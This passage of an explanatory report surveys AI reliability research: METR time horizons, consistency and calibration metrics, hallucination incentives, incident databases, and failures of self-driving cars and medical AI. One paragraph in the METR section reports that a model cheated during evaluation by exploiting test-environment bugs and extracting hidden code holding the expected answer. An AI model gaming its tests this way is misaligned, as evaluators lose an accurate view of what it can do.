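Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. From τ-bench they kept only 26 of 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

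(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. In the example above, the agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and the one that always fails the same tasks scores 1.

Consistency was low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, that score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although the models became substantially more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

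The consistency formula may contribute to this pattern. An agent that never solves a task gets a consistency score of 1 on it, while an agent that solves it half the time gets 0, so the score can fall as capability rises. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics are possible and that two benchmarks, each with a single agent set-up, cover little of what agents do in practice.

They kept safety out of the overall score, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service task less often than older ones, but wrong charges or refunds were still the most common violation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. For example, a test that checks only the final refund would miss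 an agent that showed one customer's records to another before issuing it.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, counted in the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

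P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon h is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts 80%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A user who wanted it to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% therefore had to choose tasks less than a fifth as long.

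If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, as the pⁿ model implies, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was shorter because task length only partly determines how difficult a task is for a model. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

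Extending GPT-5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

*Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (Blockchain.News) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026. That is more than seven times GPT-5's. When METR added the model, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates below that limit were also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

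Several analyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but one plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) reports in a note on its statistical model that correcting one mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

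When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projections for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are Naam's estimates, and they would exaggerate the gap if many internal tasks were impossible as stated, because an agent cannot reach 80% success at any length when more than a fifth of the tasks have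 no solution.

The rapid growth of METR's 80% horizon is compatible with the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found, because the two measure different things. A model's 80% horizon grows whenever it succeeds more often on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues try to set aside how often an agent succeeds and measure whether it behaves the same way each time and can predict when it is likely to fail. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, gains in capability alone will make agents dependable on a growing range of short tasks, but people will keep giving them longer tasks.

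### Random and systematic errors

Repeated runs can also show whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether highly capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing wrong goals or by acting erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

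Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance reflects how much its answers differ between runs. If the correct answer is B and the model picks C every time, all its error is bias. If its answers vary among A, B, C and D, much of the error is variance.

The team usually drew at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when the team compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty does not fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

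Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, incoherence, supports this only in part, because it is the proportion of error that comes from variance. If a small model has bias² of 0.30 and variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06, incoherence rises from 25% to 60% even though the larger model's errors vary less in absolute terms.

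Bias does not necessarily mean that a model has a wrong goal, since a model that has learned a false date will repeat it without pursuing anything. An agent could also pursue the same wrong goal in every run with varying success, and much of its error would then count as variance. The team also found that combining several answers reduces incoherence, so developers can remove some of the random error by running a model several times, but mistakes it makes every time will remain.

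### Calibration and the incentive to guess

People can work with an unreliable system more safely if it signals which answers to doubt. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that gives 50 answers with 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if 40 are correct, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 30 are.

A common summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

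ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, or 80%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A model can be well calibrated without giving useful warnings. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models discriminated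 worse than older ones.

Language models also state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. The model will sometimes produce false statements when nothing in the data distinguishes them from true ones, as with the birthday of an obscure person.

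They argue that hallucination then persists because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it always beats abstaining unless p is zero. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing earns

p − (1 − p) · c

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

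Benchmarks that give partial credit may still reward fabrication over admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes WildBench, which uses real user conversations and a ten-point scale, and on which an admission of ignorance can still score below a fair answer with minor fabrications. Human preferences also contribute to hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often a model must hallucinate on the questions people actually ask, and the paper cites other work that found larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

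Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

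The hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of 20%, but gives twice as many false answers. A user therefore needs to know a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

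### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise declines or hands the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers selective error if the confidence scores are informative.

Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and hands over the 200 cases in which it is least confident, which contain 80 of the errors. Coverage falls to 80%, and selective error falls from 10% to 2.5% (20 errors in 800 cases). If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, those 200 cases would contain only about 20 errors, and the error rate among the rest would still be 10%. The weak discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues measured on GAIA therefore limits how much handing over low-confidence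 cases can help agents on such tasks. A confidence rating given after a task also comes too late to stop a mistaken payment.

Out-of-distribution detection instead estimates how much an input differs from the training data, and the system hands over inputs that differ too much. For instance, a scanner might reject images from a type of machine that was not in its training data. The method can miss familiar-looking inputs whose correct answer has changed, such as a routine question about a recently changed tax rule. It is also hard to apply to language models, because their training data is so large and varied that it is unclear which inputs count as unfamiliar.

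Both methods can fail under the same shift that causes the errors. Suppose the system in the example moves to a new hospital, where it makes 300 errors in 1,000 cases but its confidence scores stay as high as before. With the old threshold, it still hands over about 200 cases. If its confidence is no longer related to correctness, these contain about 60 errors, leaving 240 among the 800 cases it answers. The selective error is then 30%, but staff get no warning from the share of cases handed over, which has not changed. KataGo's confidence failed in a similar way in the ring attack. Labelled cases from the new hospital would reveal the problem, but developers must first know that the setting has changed.

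## What incident records and case reports show

Developers often learn that a system's operating conditions have changed only after the system has harmed somebody and the harm has become public. Incident databases collect such events. They include failures that testers did not anticipate, but they omit any that went unnoticed or unreported.

### How the databases collect and sort cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that draws mainly on press reports. Its editors combine all reports of one event into a single record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they do not rule on whether the allegations are true.

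These rules exclude most failures of capability. A chatbot's wrong answer does not normally count if nobody relies on it, nor does a benchmark error. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually leave the event out, but if a worker has to cut the power, it counts as near harm.

The number of incidents in a database depends on editorial choices. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. Editors could treat it as one incident or count each family separately. Press reports also tend to lack the technical detail needed to tell whether two crashes of the same car model had the same cause.

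*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet sorts the incidents into the classes of MIT's AI Risk Repository. The model reads the reports, summarises the incident, and assigns a domain and subdomain with a short justification. It rates the severity of the harm in a second request. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

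In a July 2026 snapshot of the database's taxonomy page, 253 of 988 classified incidents (26%) fell under subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. It was the largest subdomain, ahead of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation with 193. Only eight of the 261 incidents in domain 7 fell under its other four subdomains, which include AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with human goals. Incidents involving conflicting goals may be rare, but news stories also seldom contain enough evidence to show whether a system was pursuing the wrong goal or was unable to do the task.

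The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the same classes to a larger set of incidents, 1,600 according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes the largest share, 35%, to malicious actors and 22% to domain 7. In 2025 alone, malicious actors accounted for 57%. The share of incidents under 7.3 fell between 2021 and 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*.

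Capability failures can make up a smaller share of recorded incidents even as their number grows. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year, 40 of them capability failures, and 400 incidents four years later, 80 of them capability failures. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen from 40% to 20%. Growth in deepfake scams alone could lower the share. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, and that since 2023 incidents involving deepfake video had outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

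The 26% figure is for one subdomain and the 22% figure is for a whole domain, and they come from snapshots that cover different numbers of incidents, so the difference between them does not show a decline either.

### How far to trust the labels

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small validation study. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then settled their disagreements to produce reference labels. The study compared these labels with classifications by eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

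The reviewers often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. On subdomains, some models fell short of it by about one incident in ten. After the team clarified its instructions on the AI Act, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications.

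Ten incidents are too few to establish a model's accuracy. If a model agrees with the reviewers on eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of agreement runs from about 44% to 97%. Only two of the ten incidents came from domain 7, so the pilot provides very little evidence about label 7.3. The team also reported the improvement on the same ten incidents it had used to revise its instructions, and it plans to hold back other incidents for later checks.

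The tracker's subdomains also overlap, but the model must assign each incident to only one, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it, the incident could go under false information (3.1), overreliance (5.1) or lack of capability or robustness (7.3).

The choice can change the totals considerably. If all 105 incidents under 3.1 in the July snapshot were also capability failures, the capability total would rise from 253 to 358, or 36% of classified incidents. The true overlap is unknown. The MIT team suggests that future versions could score how relevant each class is to an incident, which would show such overlaps.

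### Three failures of self-driving cars

Investigations of single cases can establish causes that a label leaves out. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors worked, and radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

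| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
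| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. It also did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking, and it relied on the human operator to respond in an emergency. The operator was looking at a phone, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

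The car still had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact. It was about 74 metres from the point of collision and needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 45 mph at the strongest braking Uber's software allowed, including the distance it travelled while braking force built up.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It also found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. A coder could therefore file the crash under overreliance instead of 7.3, although the operator would not have needed to intervene if the car's software had tracked the pedestrian properly.

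On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but struck her. According to Cruise's November recall report, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull the car over. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. It needed to stay still, although pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions.

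Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet could drive for years without having one. Cruise later admitted that it gave federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, so an official record can omit the most important part of a failure.

A software update introduced a fault in cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or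 its stop arm was out. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The car had deferred a difficult judgment to a person, as in selective prediction, but the person made the error.

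Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry in November into whether Waymo's fix was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo deployed the fix. School authorities recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

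Waymo has also recalled cars over two other road conditions, flooding and highway construction. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) describes a May 2026 recall of 3,791 driving systems that could slow down and then enter standing water on higher-speed roads. Waymo restricted where and when its cars drove while it developed a fix. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis in June after cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times.

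### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these cases, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million autonomous miles.

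The comparison required judgment because companies must report even minor crashes of automated vehicles, while human drivers often do not call the police. Researchers read the crash descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles. Part of the mileage data came from Waymo. Errors in the judgments or the mileage data could shift the result, but they would have to be very large to erase a difference of 68%.

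The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The average therefore may not hold in a new city, especially one with heavy snow.

Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271 million miles according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The company reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The insurers' study independently supports a large reduction, although it counts a different kind of crash.

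Self-driving cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness around school buses. They drive very little of their mileage near a stopped school bus, and passing one illegally usually causes no collision, so the fault barely affects the average. But one faulty software release can give thousands of cars the same weakness within weeks, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. Because the cars share software, a company can also correct the whole fleet quickly if it has found the right cause.

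### Medical systems in hospitals and clinics

Medicine has older examples of systems that performed worse in use than their developers' tests suggested. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It measured the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the paper found 0.63.

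At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other two thirds. About seven in eight alerts were for patients without sepsis, so staff would have had many false alarms to check. The model still had some value, because it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists in tests on stored photographs, but poor image quality was an obstacle when clinics used it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

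Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but the clinics had to refer patients whose images were rejected to a specialist, which could mean a long journey and time off work. Slow internet connections also delayed results. The system's accuracy on the images it accepted did not reflect these problems. As with the WILDS data on tumour detection, performance depended on where the system was used, but here conditions at the clinic mattered as well as the images.

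### Chatbots and diagnosis

A more recent trial distinguished a chatbot's medical knowledge from its usefulness to the people consulting it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The Oxford-led team randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used their usual sources.

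When the models received the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. The models alone chose the right course of action in an average of 56.3% of cases. Participants often left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

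Microsoft got a much more favourable result in its study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

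Both results can be true because they measure different parts of the process. In a simulated case, the right question produces the right information, but a patient at home may not mention a symptom, may misunderstand a question, or may ignore the answer. Suppose a user describes the important symptoms 60% of the time, the model then identifies the condition 95% of the time, and the user recognises it among the model's suggestions 60% of the time. If all three steps must succeed, the overall success rate is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 34%, and a model that always identified the condition would raise it only to 36%.

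The models in the Oxford trial are also much older than Microsoft's system. A newer chatbot that asks better follow-up questions could improve the first step, and clearer advice could improve the last. Microsoft's study is strong evidence that AI can diagnose difficult cases better than generalists under its test conditions. Finding out whether patients benefit requires trials that measure real patients' treatment and health.

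### From incidents to rates

A single well-documented incident can show how a failure happened and refute a claim that the system never fails in that way. For example, Waymo reported that a change to its traffic prediction could interfere with an older rule about priority vehicles. Engineers can now test for that combination.

Estimating how often it fails requires the number of uses as well. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

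reported incidents = uses × harmful failures per use × share of failures reported

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in one year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 5% of those cases reach an incident database. The database will record five incidents. Later, people use an improved version 20 million times, one use in 50,000 causes harm, and journalists report 10% of the cases. The database will then record 40 incidents, eight times as many, although each use is one-fifth as likely to cause harm. The number of harmful uses has still risen, from 100 to 400.

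Companies and regulators can supply the mileage for robotaxis, but outsiders don't know the number of relevant uses for most chatbots and hospital tools, or what share of their failures becomes public. Atherton and McGregor, whose guide covers the AI Incident Database, warn against using its counts to compare safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting. Mandatory reporting will fill only part of the gap. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents.
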